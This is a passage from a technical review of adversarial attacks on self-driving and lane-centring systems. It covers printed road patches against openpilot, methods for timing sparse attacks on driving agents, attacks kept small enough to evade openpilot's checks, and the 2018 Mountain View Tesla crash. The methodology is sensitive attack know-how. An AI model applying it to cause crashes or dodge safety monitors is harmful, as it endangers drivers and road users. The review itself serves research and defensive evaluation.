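Designing such a patch is harder than designing a sign for a recorded video, because the car's reaction changes what its camera records next. Sato and colleagues therefore calculated the car's movement and warped the next recorded image to match, much as Bojarski and colleagues did in their simulator. Openpilot's separate controller also offers no usable gradient, so they optimised the patch to bend the desired path, which the controller then turned into steering.

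They tested openpilot 0.7.0, from December 2019, on 40 clips of real driving, half from highways and half from local roads. Each clip was used for one attack to the left and one to the right. The faintest version of the patch succeeded in 97.5% of the 80 cases, and two more visible versions succeeded in all of them. The attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average to succeed. Patches designed without accounting for the car's own movement did much worse, as the table shows for different patch lengths.

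| Length of patch | Full method | Designed from a single frame |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% |

A time of 0.9 seconds is close to the fastest the steering allows. As calculated earlier, openpilot limits the front wheels to turning about 1.4° per second. A car at 29 metres per second (65 mph) whose front wheels turn steadily at this rate moves 0.735 metres sideways in about 0.8 seconds, by which point the wheels are only 1.2° off. This is good evidence that a small steering error can take a car out of its lane if nothing counteracts it. With the tyre slip measured on the Nissan Leaf, the same manoeuvre would take roughly 1.2 seconds, still less than half the driver's reaction time.

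The error is small but sustained. At highway speed, the car covers 26 metres in the 0.9 seconds it takes to leave the lane. It started 7 metres before a patch 24 to 36 metres long, so it was still on the patch at that point, and the network had no clean road on which to correct the error. Short patches succeed less often, which fits this explanation.

Cars don't all approach a patch from the same position, so Sato and colleagues tried 27 starting positions across almost the whole width of the lane and added random shifts to the car's position while it drove. The success rate stayed at 95% or more even when the car was on average a metre away from the position the patch was designed for. They also tested three versions of openpilot's lane-detection network. Patches succeeded in at least 90% of cases against the version they were designed for, and in 63% on average against the other versions.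 This is far above the 4% that Deng and colleagues found for electronic perturbations transferred to another network, but Sato and colleagues transferred patches only between versions of one company's product, and the two studies define success differently.

Sato and colleagues had so far tested the patches only in edited video. To check that printed ones would work, they printed a road and a patch at a scale of 1:12 and pointed openpilot's own camera at them. With the patch, the system output a steering angle of 24.5° to the left, compared with the 23.4° they had calculated and 0.9° to the right without the patch. (These again look like steering wheel angles, so the front wheels would turn by about 1.4°.) Under 12 lighting conditions, from sunset to an overcast midday, the angle stayed between 20° and 24°. Because the camera stood still, the test couldn't show whether a car would leave its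 lane.

They also connected openpilot to the LGSVL simulator and placed a patch in the simulated lane, with a concrete barrier beside a highway or an oncoming truck on a local road. The car hit the barrier or the truck from all 18 starting positions, in ten runs each. When it started off centre, it correctly steered back toward the middle of the lane before the patch took effect. In a similar simulation by Liang and colleagues, the car drifted into the opposite lane but recovered after passing the patch. A longer patch, or an obstacle reached before the patch ends, leaves the car no chance to recover.

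Finally, they drove a Toyota Camry with openpilot at 45 km/h toward cardboard boxes just outside its lane. They fed false lane-detection results, recorded in the simulator, directly into the software instead of placing a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. Its automatic emergency braking never intervened. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the lane-departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same false lane lines.

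### Changed angles, lane departures and crashes

The table sets out what each group measured and who, or what, was driving at the time.

| Work | Pattern | Driver | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boloor and colleagues | Lines in a simulator | Network | Lane departures and collisions |
| Tencent Keen Security Lab | Stickers on a test track | Tesla Autopilot | Entry into the oncoming lane |
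| Zhou and colleagues | Printed billboard | Human | Angle, calculated from video |
| Kong and colleagues | Printed sign | Human | Angle, then time to the curb |
| Buddareddygari and colleagues | Object in a racing game | Network | Closeness to a chosen place |
| Sato and colleagues | Patch in edited video | openpilot, with calculated motion | Lane departures |
| | Printed scale model | None (fixed camera) | Angle |
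| | Patch in a simulator | openpilot | Collisions |
| | None (false data in a real car) | openpilot | Collisions with boxes |

Only the Tesla test combined a real pattern with a full-size car that was steering itself. Sato and colleagues tested separately how a printed patch affects the steering angle and whether false lane lines lead to a collision, but they did not test the full sequence from patch to collision. They explain that openpilot would not engage on their car below 45 km/h and that they had no private track where they could lay a patch. Their results make a real attack plausible but do not establish how often it would work.

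The gap is wider for corners. Zhou et al. and Kong et al. used printed signs only on straight roads, Kong et al. for safety reasons. The cars that missed a bend because of a pattern were in CARLA and a racing game. In the clearest case, the right turn in CARLA, the network steered the wrong way rather than a degree or two off.

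## How attackers identify the critical moments of a drive

A pattern on the road takes effect at a fixed place, regardless of traffic. An attacker who alters the camera feed, or other data that the driving network receives, can wait for a critical moment, when an error of a given size is much more likely than usual to end in a lane departure or collision. Wu and colleagues wrote about critical time points but gave no method for finding them. Research on finding critical moments began in 2017 with video games and later moved to simulated driving. It deals mostly with agents (programs that choose one action after another) trained by reinforcement learning.

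### The attack-budget problem

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, stated the problem formally. A game or drive has L time steps. At step t, the agent receives an observation sₜ, such as an image, and the attacker either interferes (bₜ = 1) or doesn't (bₜ = 0). If the attacker interferes, the agent receives sₜ + δₜ instead, where δₜ is the perturbation. The attacker then tries to

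minimise R(s₁ + b₁δ₁, …, s_L + b_Lδ_L)

subject to b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L ≤ Γ

where R is the total reward the agent can expect, and Γ is the attack budget, the number of steps at which the attacker may interfere. Γ is much smaller than L, mainly because a monitoring system is more likely to notice an attack that never stops.

An attacker who can either attack or wait at each of a drive's L steps has 2^L possible timings. For a drive of 400 steps, that number has 121 digits. Limiting the number of attacked steps leaves far fewer options. For example, there are only 4,525 ways to pick one, two or three steps out of 30. But the attacker also has to choose a steering angle for each attacked step, and with 200 possible angles, the 4,525 timings become about 32 billion plans. Each plan needs its own simulated drive, because one altered action changes what the agent observes afterwards. On a real road,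 the attacker can't go back and try another plan.

An attacker can realistically test every option only for a single intervention in a simulator, where trying 200 angles at each of 400 steps takes 80,000 drives. Otherwise the attacker needs a shortcut. Lin and colleagues first decide when to attack and then how, and most later work does the same. Deciding when to attack requires some measure of how critical the current step is.

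### Clues in the agent's own output

Lin and colleagues' measure is the gap between the agent's most and least preferred actions. Many game-playing networks output a probability π(s, a) for each action a, and the gap is

c(s) = max π(s, a) − min π(s, a)

The attacker interferes whenever c reaches a threshold β, so a higher threshold means fewer attacks. In the video game Pong, c is small while the ball is far from the agent's paddle, because it hardly matters where the paddle goes. Just before the ball arrives, the agent strongly prefers one direction, so c is large. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a perturbation at step 25 had no effect on the score, but one at step 84 made the paddle move down instead of up and miss the ball.

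On average across five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking every step. None of the games was a driving task.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, used a different signal, the agent's value estimate. The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*). Many agents estimate this value as part of their training. Kos and Song interfered in Pong only when the estimate exceeded 1.4, reasoning that the agent was then close to scoring.

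In tests on the game Pong, the timed attack altered about 120 frames per game. A blind attack on every tenth frame altered about 125 and did much less damage. Both used the same kind of perturbation with the same bound, which suggests that timing made the difference. In a third version, the attacker computed a new perturbation only every tenth frame but kept applying the last one in between. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. At least in Pong, an attacker with a slow computer can therefore skip most of the calculation, but leaving frames unaltered without choosing which ones weakens the attack.

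Neither measure carries over easily to steering. The action gap requires a list of actions, which a network that outputs a single steering angle doesn't have. More fundamentally, both measures track how much reward is at stake, which isn't the same as danger. On an open straight, the expected reward can be high because the car is going fast, and the network may score keeping the wheel straight far above other actions, yet the car has time to correct an error.

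Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that rules for timing an attack depend on thresholds set by hand and ignore the attack's long-term effect. They also point out that published rules contradict each other. Some trigger an attack when the agent's estimates for its actions differ widely, and others, to stay stealthy, only when the estimates differ little.

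### Predicting the damage in a racing simulator

A more direct approach is to predict what each possible intervention would do. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried this on TORCS, a car-racing simulator, in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The driver they attacked controls only the steering, by outputting a single number from -1 to 1. It receives sensor readings, such as speed, distance from the middle of the track and laser range measurements, rather than camera images.

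The attacker first trains a separate network to predict the next state of the car from its current state and the steering. During a drive, the attacker then repeats the following procedure at every step:

1. Predict where the car will be three steps later without an attack.
2. Go through 200 steering angles between full left and full right, and predict where the car would be three steps later if it used that angle for one step and then drove normally.
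3. For each angle, calculate how much the car's distance from the middle of the track would differ from the distance predicted without an attack.
4. If the difference exceeds a threshold, perturb the sensor readings so that the driver chooses that angle. Otherwise wait for the next step.

In an example from Sun and colleagues, the attacker waits at step 36 because no steering angle is dangerous enough. At step 64, one angle would put the car far off course by step 67, so the attacker strikes.

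One intervention per drive was enough, and it usually ended in a collision or loss of control. On a sample drive, the method predicted the critical moments with an accuracy of 81.5%. For comparison, Sun and colleagues also trained a driver that chooses among seven steering positions, because the method of Lin and colleagues needs a list of actions. To do the same damage, that method had to attack about 80 steps out of 400, or 20%. (The figure of 25% that Sun and colleagues quote in their introduction is the average for Atari games.)

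The two methods also chose different parts of the track. The damage prediction favoured steps 105 to 135, when the car was close to a corner. The action gap was largest in steps 65 to 95, on a straight. Sun and colleagues explain that the driver earns more reward on the straight and so has a stronger preference there, although these steps aren't critical. Near the corner the car is less stable, and a wrong steering angle easily makes it crash.

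This is the most direct support so far for the idea that a corner is a critical moment for steering. But the result depends on the measure used, since an attacker who relied on the action gap would have concluded that straights matter most. The evidence also comes from a single track and a racing car, which corners much closer to the limit of its tyres than a car in town does.

The steering errors were probably large, too, since the attacker could choose any angle up to full lock. If the front wheels of the example car used earlier turned to 20° at 20 metres per second, following that curve would take a sideways acceleration of 54 m/s², more than five times what its tyres can provide, so the car would slide. It is hardly surprising that one such step can wreck a drive, but this doesn't show that an error of 1° or 2° at the same moment would do so.

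How the attacker forces the chosen angle is less clear, because Sun and colleagues describe a perturbation method for networks that choose among a set of classes. They do not explain how they applied it to a driving network that outputs one number.

Lin and colleagues had already used prediction for a second attack, which lures an agent towards a chosen state. In three of the five games, it succeeded in more than 70% of attempts within 40 steps. It gives the attacker control over the outcome, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps attacked, because it interferes at every step along the way.

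### An adversary that learns when to act

To predict damage, an attacker must first decide what counts as damage, such as distance from the middle of the track. Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, left this to a second agent, the adversary, which they trained by reinforcement learning to cause collisions. At each step the adversary outputs two numbers. One determines whether to attack, and the other is the action that the driver should be tricked into taking. The adversary receives the same information as the driver, along with the driver's intended action and the number of attacks left. It earns a reward only for a collision. (Sun and colleagues also built a learned adversary, but did not report tests of it on the racing car.)

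The task was to turn left across traffic at a junction without lights in the traffic simulator SUMO. Each drive lasted at most 30 steps. The table compares four drivers trained by different methods. It gives the share of 100 test drives that ended in a collision, with the average number of interventions in brackets. All the attacks used gradient-sign perturbations.

| Driver | No attack | Learned timing | Attack at every step | Random action at every step |
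|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 96% (2.5) | 98% (17.4) | 46% (25.8) |
| SAC | 0% | 88% (2.7) | 94% (20.1) | 47% (24.6) |
| TD3 | 20% | 94% (2.0) | 100% (17.4) | 76% (22.2) |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 94% (2.8) | 100% (16.7) | 49% (23.9) |

For the PPO driver, two or three well-timed interventions caused practically as many collisions as an attack that continued until the crash, so most of the interventions in the continuous attack were evidently unnecessary. An attacker that interfered about 25 times per drive but aimed for a random action each time caused far fewer collisions (last column).

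The table doesn't include an attack that makes two or three interventions at random times but chooses the action as carefully as the learned adversary does. Without that comparison, one can't tell how much of the effect comes from timing and how much from the choice of action. Kos and Song's test is stronger in this respect, although they ran it only on Pong.

The driver in these tests controlled only the car's acceleration. SUMO moved the car along its route, so no attack could push it out of its lane. The results support the claim that a few interventions at critical moments can be as dangerous as a continuous attack, but the tests did not directly examine steering attacks. A left turn across traffic may also be especially easy to attack, because the car has to pass through a gap between other vehicles and a badly timed burst of acceleration is enough to make it miss the gap.

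The results for different traffic densities fit this explanation. When Fan and colleagues reduced the probability that a new vehicle arrives in a given second from 0.5 to 0.3, the timed attack caused collisions in 64% to 82% of drives, depending on the driver. When they raised it to 0.7, the attack caused collisions in 88% to 96% of drives. With fewer vehicles around, a wrong action is less likely to cause a crash, even if the attacker times it well.

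Fan and colleagues call their attack black-box, but both methods they use to compute perturbations need gradients, which normally require white-box access. They also tested an attacker who overwrites the acceleration command directly. This attacker made the PPO driver collide in every test drive, with an average of 1.6 interventions per drive.

A small budget makes the adversary harder to train because it gets few chances to learn what works. In a follow-up, *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) first trained a network to imitate successful attacks from earlier experiments. They then used it to guide a new adversary and gradually reduced the network's influence as the adversary improved. In the tests they describe in most detail, this raised both the collision rate and the damage per intervention by more than 10% compared with training from scratch.

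Li and colleagues let the number of attacks vary instead of fixing it in advance. Their attacker's reward combines two terms, balanced by a weighting factor. The first is the share of attacks that change the agent's action minus the share of steps attacked, and the second is the loss in the agent's total reward. The attacker can intervene more often in a difficult drive, but someone still has to choose the weight by hand, as with the thresholds that Li and colleagues criticise.

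*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) concludes from earlier work that failures in autonomous driving often depend on a few critical states or timing windows. The main supporting work it describes is an expert-guided attack that uses few interventions and closely resembles the follow-up by Fan and colleagues. If the two are the same work, the conclusion rests largely on evidence from drivers that control only their speed, and it should not count as independent evidence.

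### Whether the attack would work at that moment

A moment is useful to an attacker only if the perturbation also has the intended effect. Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris (2022) used this condition to decide when to attack in *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles*. They attacked a guidance system that finds a target, such as the car in front, in the camera image and steers to keep it centred. The attacker's software runs on the vehicle and perturbs the camera image to make the system detect the target in the wrong place.

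One network chooses the false position. Another generates the perturbation in a single pass, because recomputing it by optimisation took about a second per image. A third component predicts how well the perturbation will work, and the attacker interferes only if the expected error for the chosen position is better than the average over all positions.

In four simulated scenarios, this rule limited the attack to between 43% and 73% of frames. The table compares the resulting collision rates with those of the same attack on every frame, based on 50 drives each.

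| Scenario | Every frame | Selected frames | Share of frames selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flying to a car | 76% | 52% | 55% |
| Cars and trucks | 36% | 20% | 43% |
| Following a car | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Following a car in traffic | 2% | 10% | 50% |

The saving is much smaller than in the work of Sun and colleagues or Fan and colleagues, and in the first two scenarios it led to many fewer collisions. This is expected from a rule based only on whether the perturbation will work, because a false detection on an empty road may succeed and still do no harm.

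The expected damage of an intervention is roughly the chance that it works multiplied by the damage it does if it works. The measures used by Lin, Kos, Sun and their respective colleagues estimate that damage, while the rule used by Yoon and colleagues estimates the chance of success. Fan and colleagues' adversary learns both together, because it receives no reward unless a collision follows.

For steering, the first factor can be zero. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that in one driving system, rules based on satellite positioning prevent steering attacks at 30% or more of the locations in a simulated town, so timing the attack would not help there.

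### Few interventions and small interventions

Wu and colleagues claimed that a weak attack can be dangerous at a critical time. The studies in this section mostly tested strong, brief attacks instead. The table separates three quantities that are easy to confuse: the number of steps attacked, the size of the change to the input, and the size of the resulting error in the agent's action.

| Work | Steps attacked | Change to the input | Effect at an attacked step |
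|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 25% | About 2 of 255 brightness levels | The least preferred action |
| Kos and Song | About 120 per game | About a quarter of a brightness level | Away from the best action |
| Sun and colleagues (TORCS) | 1 per drive | No bound stated | Any steering angle |
| Fan and colleagues (2024) | 2 to 3 of at most 30 | Bounded | Any acceleration, up to 7.6 m/s² |
| Yoon and colleagues | 43% to 73% | Scaled by a factor of 0.05 | A false target position |

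The brightness levels assume that pixel values run from 0 to 1, as Lin and colleagues state and Kos and Song's noise levels suggest. Kos and Song's attack is infrequent and nearly invisible, yet each perturbation can reverse the direction of the paddle. An agent with only a few possible actions cannot make a slight error. The same is true of the racing driver with seven steering positions. If these are evenly spaced, its smallest possible error is a third of the way from straight ahead to full lock.

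The follow-up by Fan and colleagues is unusual in varying the budget and the size of the perturbation separately. The table gives collision rates for the network that imitates earlier attacks, before any further training. The two tasks are the left turn and merging onto a main road. ε bounds the perturbation to the driver's numerical inputs, such as the speeds and distances of nearby vehicles.

| Bound ε | Budget | Left turn | Merging |
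|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 51% | 16% |
| 0.05 | 7 | 67% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 69% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 83% | 46% |

In the left turn, doubling the size of the perturbation helped the attacker about as much as three more interventions, so an attacker limited to small perturbations can apparently compensate by intervening more often. In the merging task, only more interventions helped, and larger perturbations did slightly worse. Causing a collision while merging may take sustained interference over several steps, in which case the critical "moment" is a longer stretch of the drive. But the imitating network was far from an ideal attacker, so a better one might have needed fewer steps.

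There is also a trade-off between the size of a steering error and how long it lasts. Without tyre slip or corrections, an error of 10° in one frame turns a car as far as an error of 1° in each of ten frames. At 20 frames per second, ten frames last half a second, during which the network can begin to steer back. An attack that is both weak and brief would therefore turn the car much less than the attacks in these studies. The network may have less room to correct the error near a corner, but none of these experiments limited the steering error to a degree or two.

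Recent papers have moved towards attacks that take time into account, though against other targets. *STA* (2026) criticises existing attacks for perturbing each step independently and ignoring how effects develop over time, and tests driving agents that combine several kinds of sensor. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) perturbs only selected frames of a driving video to mislead models that answer questions about it. It selects the frames that best match a text description of the scene, which may not be the dangerous ones. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacks networks that plan a path, but its image perturbations take 2 to 5 minutes of computing per recorded drive, so an attacker would probably have to prepare them before the critical moment.

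To test Wu and colleagues' claim directly, researchers could apply the universal perturbation for a limited number of frames, at chosen moments in some drives and at random moments in others, and count how often the car leaves its lane. Sun and colleagues came close to measuring the most important quantity, the smallest single-step steering error that causes a crash at each point on the track. For one sample drive, they mapped which steering angles at which steps led to a crash. The smallest error at each step is the distance from the driver's normal steering to the nearest dangerous angle, but they did not report it.

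## Timed steering errors and the driver's chance to react

In a car with lane centering, an attacker who wants to cause an accident has to do so before the supervising driver intervenes. The studies of critical moments described so far did not include a driver. When a driver is supervising, a moment can also be critical because the driver has too little time left to react.

### How large an error a driver can catch

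Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, define the time to hazard as the time from the start of an attack to an unsafe state, such as leaving the lane. (The billboard study was by a different Zhou.) Within that time, the driver has to notice the problem, begin to act and complete the correction. The paper puts the average reaction time at 2.5 seconds. It also describes an openpilot design principle that a wrong steering command should take at least one second to carry the car across a lane line, so that the driver can respond, but one second is too short for a driver with the average reaction time.

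The drift formula gives the largest steering error that still lets the driver act before the car reaches the line. The table assumes a straight road, a speed of 20 metres per second, a lane margin of 0.9 metres and a constant error that the network does not correct. The last column uses the tyre slip measured on the Nissan Leaf.

| Time before the driver acts | Largest error, no tyre slip | Largest error, with tyre slip |
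|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 0.70° | 1.3° |
| 1.8 s | 0.21° | 0.42° |
| 2.5 s | 0.11° | 0.22° |

Because the drift grows with the square of the time, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react instead of one can cope with less than a sixth of the steering error. Even these limits are too high, since the car is still moving sideways when the driver begins to correct it. If the driver steers back only as strongly as the error steered away, the car drifts the same distance again before it runs parallel to the lane, so the permissible errors are half as large.

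A steering error of 0.25 degrees, which Wu and colleagues dismissed, is larger than both values in the last row of the table, so a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react would act too late.

### Timing an attack on openpilot

Zhou and colleagues tested timed attacks on openpilot 0.8.9 in the CARLA simulator. This version predates the redesigns in 0.10 and 0.11. They assumed an attacker who can monitor the car's speed and position and alter openpilot's commands to the steering, accelerator and brakes. Because such an attack bypasses the neural network, the experiment shows how a wrong command affects the car, but not whether a perturbed image could produce that command.

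In each 50-second run, the car approached a slower vehicle at 60 mph. The attacker followed simple rules about when to act. If the car was within 10 centimetres of the edge of its lane and above a set speed, the attacker steered towards that edge. If the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead and the gap was shorter than a limit of two to three seconds, the attacker accelerated. Zhou and colleagues tried acceleration, braking, steering left, steering right, and steering combined with either acceleration or braking, in 240 runs each.

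The study compared this attack with three partly random strategies. A hazard meant getting too close to the vehicle ahead, stopping for no reason or leaving the lane, and an accident meant a collision.

| Start of attack | Duration | Hazards | Accidents | Runs with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random, 0.5 to 2.5 s | 39.8% | 22.9% | 22.6% |
| Random | 2.5 s | 53.5% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
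| Chosen from the situation | Random, 0.5 to 2.5 s | 26.9% | 23.1% | 14.6% |
| Chosen from the situation | Chosen from the situation | 83.4% | 44.5% | 0.3% |

The fully timed attack had a large lead in hazards but a smaller one in accidents, partly because 471 of its 1,201 hazards came from the two kinds of attack that involve braking, and none of those hazards ended in a collision.

The fully timed attack also used smaller changes to the commands than the other strategies, to avoid triggering openpilot's checks. When Zhou and colleagues ran it with the larger changes, it caused hazards in 76.6% of runs and accidents in 55.0%. These figures allow a fairer comparison with the random strategies, and they show a wider lead in accidents for the fully timed attack.

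But the table is poor evidence that the starting moment matters. When the duration was random, attacks that began at a chosen moment caused fewer hazards than attacks that began at a random one, and about as many accidents. Duration seems to have made the difference. The random strategies lasted at most 2.5 seconds, while the fully timed attack apparently continued for as long as necessary. Its acceleration attacks took 5 seconds on average to create a hazard.

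For acceleration attacks, Zhou and colleagues mapped the starting time against the duration. In the example they show, attacks caused a hazard only if they began after about 24 to 25 seconds and lasted at least 1.5 seconds. This is a clear critical window, but it concerns a car catching up with the vehicle ahead. They published no such map for steering and did not break down the results of the random strategies by type of attack, so how much timing adds to a steering attack remains unknown.

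### Right into the guardrail, left into nothing

The steering results differ sharply between the two sides. The next table gives the number of runs out of 240 that ended in a hazard or a collision, with the average time to hazard in brackets. All the attacks began at a chosen moment, and the two limits restrict how much the attacker may alter the steering.

| Attack | Hazards, limit 0.5° | Collisions, limit 0.5° | Hazards, limit 0.25° | Collisions, limit 0.25° |
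|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering left | 187 (1.11 s) | 175 | 90 (1.33 s) | 1 |
| Steering right | 240 (1.63 s) | 240 | 240 (1.39 s) | 240 |
| Steering and acceleration | 240 (1.51 s) | 240 | 240 (1.47 s) | 240 |
| Steering and braking | 138 (2.63 s) | 17 | 240 (2.77 s) | 0 |

With the smaller limit, steering right took the car out of its lane after 1.39 seconds on average, and every run ended in a collision. Steering left caused only one collision. The car was on a left-hand curve, in a lane close to the guardrail on the right. Zhou and colleagues say this is why steering left was less effective with the larger limit, and it presumably also explains the much bigger difference between right and left with the smaller one.

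Halving the limit reduced the collisions on the left from 175 to 1 and made no difference on the right. So the size of error needed to cause a crash depended heavily on what was beside the car. This fits the claim Wu and colleagues make about corners, because an error to the right on a left-hand curve makes the car run wide. But all the runs used the same stretch of road, which had both a curve and a guardrail. A guardrail equally close to a straight road might have produced the same result.

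Steering right also took longer to cause a hazard with the larger limit than with the smaller one, the opposite of what one would expect. Zhou and colleagues don't explain this, or why steering combined with braking caused so few collisions. The low number of collisions may be partly because a slower car drifts less in the same time.

The simulated car kept its lane badly even without an attack. It crossed a lane marking 0.46 times per second, or about 23 times in a 50-second run, so the attacker rarely had to wait long for it to come within 10 centimetres of the edge. A car that stays in the middle of its lane would offer fewer chances to attack. The attack-free runs contained no hazards despite these crossings, so a hazard must mean more than touching a line, but Zhou and colleagues do not say how far past the line the car had to go.

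### A quarter of a degree of what?

In the formula that defines the attack, the 0.25° limit applies to the change in steering, and Zhou and colleagues do not state the interval over which they measure that change. We therefore cannot conclude from these results that a steering error of 0.25° drove the car into the guardrail.

Their simulation updates the commands every 10 milliseconds, and Sato and colleagues give openpilot's own limit as 0.25° per 10 milliseconds. If the interval here is also 10 milliseconds and the angle is that of the steering wheel, the front wheels could be about 2° off after 1.39 seconds. With a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and no tyre slip, the car would have moved about 3 metres sideways by then at 60 mph, or 1 metre at 35 mph.

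A constant error of 0.25° at the front wheels would move the car 1.1 metres at 60 mph in the same time, so the result also fits that reading. A constant error of 0.25° at the steering wheel would move it only about 7 centimetres. The experiment shows that commands within openpilot's limits can cause a crash, but does not establish how small the steering error was.

### A driver who doesn't watch the road

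The driver in these simulations was a short program that braked 2.5 seconds after detecting an alert or a command beyond openpilot's usual limits. It did not respond to the car leaving its lane. It therefore rarely detected attacks that stayed within those limits, and it prevented one hazard in 1,440 runs.

A person watching the road might well do better against the slower attacks, such as those that accelerate the car for 5 seconds. But when the attacker steered right, the car left its lane after 1.39 seconds, so a driver with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds would respond too late even if they noticed the error at once. The results with the larger limits support this, because the simulated driver noticed those attacks and prevented hazards in 83% of the acceleration runs, but in none of the runs with steering alone.

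The simulation also left out the separate adapter between the openpilot software and the car, which does some of the safety checking. Zhou and colleagues instead kept the fully timed attack's commands within the limits that the adapter enforces. They also left out automatic emergency braking and other protections that a real car may have, so the collision rates should not be read as rates for cars on the road.

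### Faults in openpilot before any attack

In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) studied faults rather than attacks. They inserted errors into the data that openpilot 0.4.2 received from its camera, radar and other sensors. Because openpilot's own vision software was not open source, they wrote a lane detector to replace it. They ran it on recorded road images, which they shifted sideways as the simulated car moved.

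They, too, compared faults triggered by the driving situation with faults at random times. Of the triggered faults that became active, 35.8% led to a hazard, compared with 29.0% of the random ones. But the trigger condition never arose in about a third of the runs, so triggered faults caused hazards in only 23.3% of all 5,640 runs, fewer than the random faults did. The comparison also mixes timing with duration, much like the later one, because the random faults lasted until the end of the run, while the triggered ones stopped when the condition no longer held.

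The trigger was not well suited to steering because it depended on the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead, which determine when a car should brake, and not on the car's position in its lane.

When Rubaiyat and colleagues falsified the lane positions from the vision software, 539 of 540 triggered faults led to a hazard, usually a car outside its lane. Of the 600 faults injected at random times, 470 did. Nothing happened when they falsified the camera's estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead, because openpilot relied mainly on radar for that. The steering had no second source of lane positions. The paper does not give the size of the errors added to the lane positions, so they may have been large.

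Errors of up to 45° to either side in the measured steering angle were evidently less harmful than errors in lane perception. They led to a hazard in 31% of the triggered cases and 38.5% of the random ones.

Rubaiyat and colleagues were more optimistic, concluding that drivers generally have enough time to react to an alert. When openpilot raised an alert before a hazard, it came 2.71 to 6.08 seconds ahead on average, depending on the traffic scenario, and they assumed that a driver reacts to a visual warning in about 1.8 seconds. With the 2.5 seconds that Zhou and colleagues assumed, the shortest of these averages leaves a margin of only 0.2 seconds. In 30.5% of the hazards caused by triggered faults, openpilot gave no alert, so the driver would have had to notice the error unaided.

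### How quickly do drivers react?

Neither study measured anyone's reactions. Rubaiyat and colleagues took their figure from earlier work on warnings. Zhou and colleagues cite a California handbook for commercial drivers and the paper by Sato and colleagues, who had already used 2.5 seconds. The agreement between the two attack studies therefore doesn't independently confirm the figure.

A single average also leaves out the most important factor, which is what the driver is doing when the error begins. In the simulation, reaction time starts when the driver perceives an alert or an anomaly. Without an alert, the driver first has to see that the car is leaving its lane, and a driver who isn't looking may never see it. But a driver with both hands on the wheel may feel it turn before the car has moved noticeably. Real drives offer a little evidence on both cases.

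### Mountain View, 2018

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot left its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph. The driver died. The official account is the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

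The car was in the second lane from the left, with an exit lane to its left. A gore, a widening triangle of pavement not meant for traffic, separated the two lanes, and the barrier stood at its far end. The car's records show the steering wheel angles in the last seconds.

| Time before impact | Steering wheel | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 s | 1.6° left | 64.2 mph |
| 5.9 s | 5.6° left | 64.05 mph |
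| 4.9 s | 0.8° left | 63.1 mph |
| 3.9 s | 0.3° right | 61.9 mph |
| 2.9 s | 1.1° right | 62.35 mph |
| 1.9 s | 1.0° right | 65.25 mph |
| 0.9 s | 3.8° left | 68.4 mph |

At a steering ratio between 12 and 20, a steering-wheel angle of 5.6° corresponds to about 0.3° to 0.5° at the front wheels. The sideways acceleration recorded at that moment was 0.122 g. If it lasted one second, the car turned by 2.4° and then drifted left at 1.2 metres per second. A steering error of the size Wu and colleagues had in mind started a fatal crash on a highway, with no sharp corner.

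Unlike in the model of a constant steering error, the steering was nearly straight again a second later, and within two seconds the car was driving down the middle of the gore. The line on the right side of the gore was faded, and Tesla's engineers thought Autopilot had probably either briefly lost track of its lane or found a stronger line on the left side. Autopilot may have taken the gore for a lane and centred the car in it. If so, the correcting loop was working, but around the wrong centre line, and it would have countered any drift back towards the proper lane.

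The NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot steering the car into the gore because of the system's limitations, and to the driver's failure to respond, probably because a game on his phone distracted him and he relied too much on the system. He had 5.9 seconds between the steering movement and the impact, more than twice the reaction time that Zhou and colleagues assume. Autopilot gave no alert when the car entered the gore, and the car detected no force from his hands on the wheel.

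The case also shows that time to hazard and time to impact can differ considerably. The car was out of its lane within two seconds, but the driver then had almost four more to brake or steer. With a guardrail right beside the lane, as in the simulation, a driver has much less time to react after the hazard.

The driver had apparently corrected the same error before. The NTSB found two earlier drives, on 27 February and 19 March, in which Autopilot steered left in what appeared to be the same area. Both times the car detected his hands on the wheel, and he corrected the steering within two seconds. On 27 February, according to GlobalSpec's *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?*, Autopilot turned the steering wheel 6° to the left, and the correction two seconds later was only 1.3° to the right. That error was easy to correct, although it was slightly larger than the one before the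 fatal crash.

Of the evidence here, these two drives come closest to a measured reaction to an unexpected steering movement, but the average driver would probably react more slowly. The driver knew about the problem and had complained about it to his family and a friend. Someone who had never seen the car do this might have hesitated longer.

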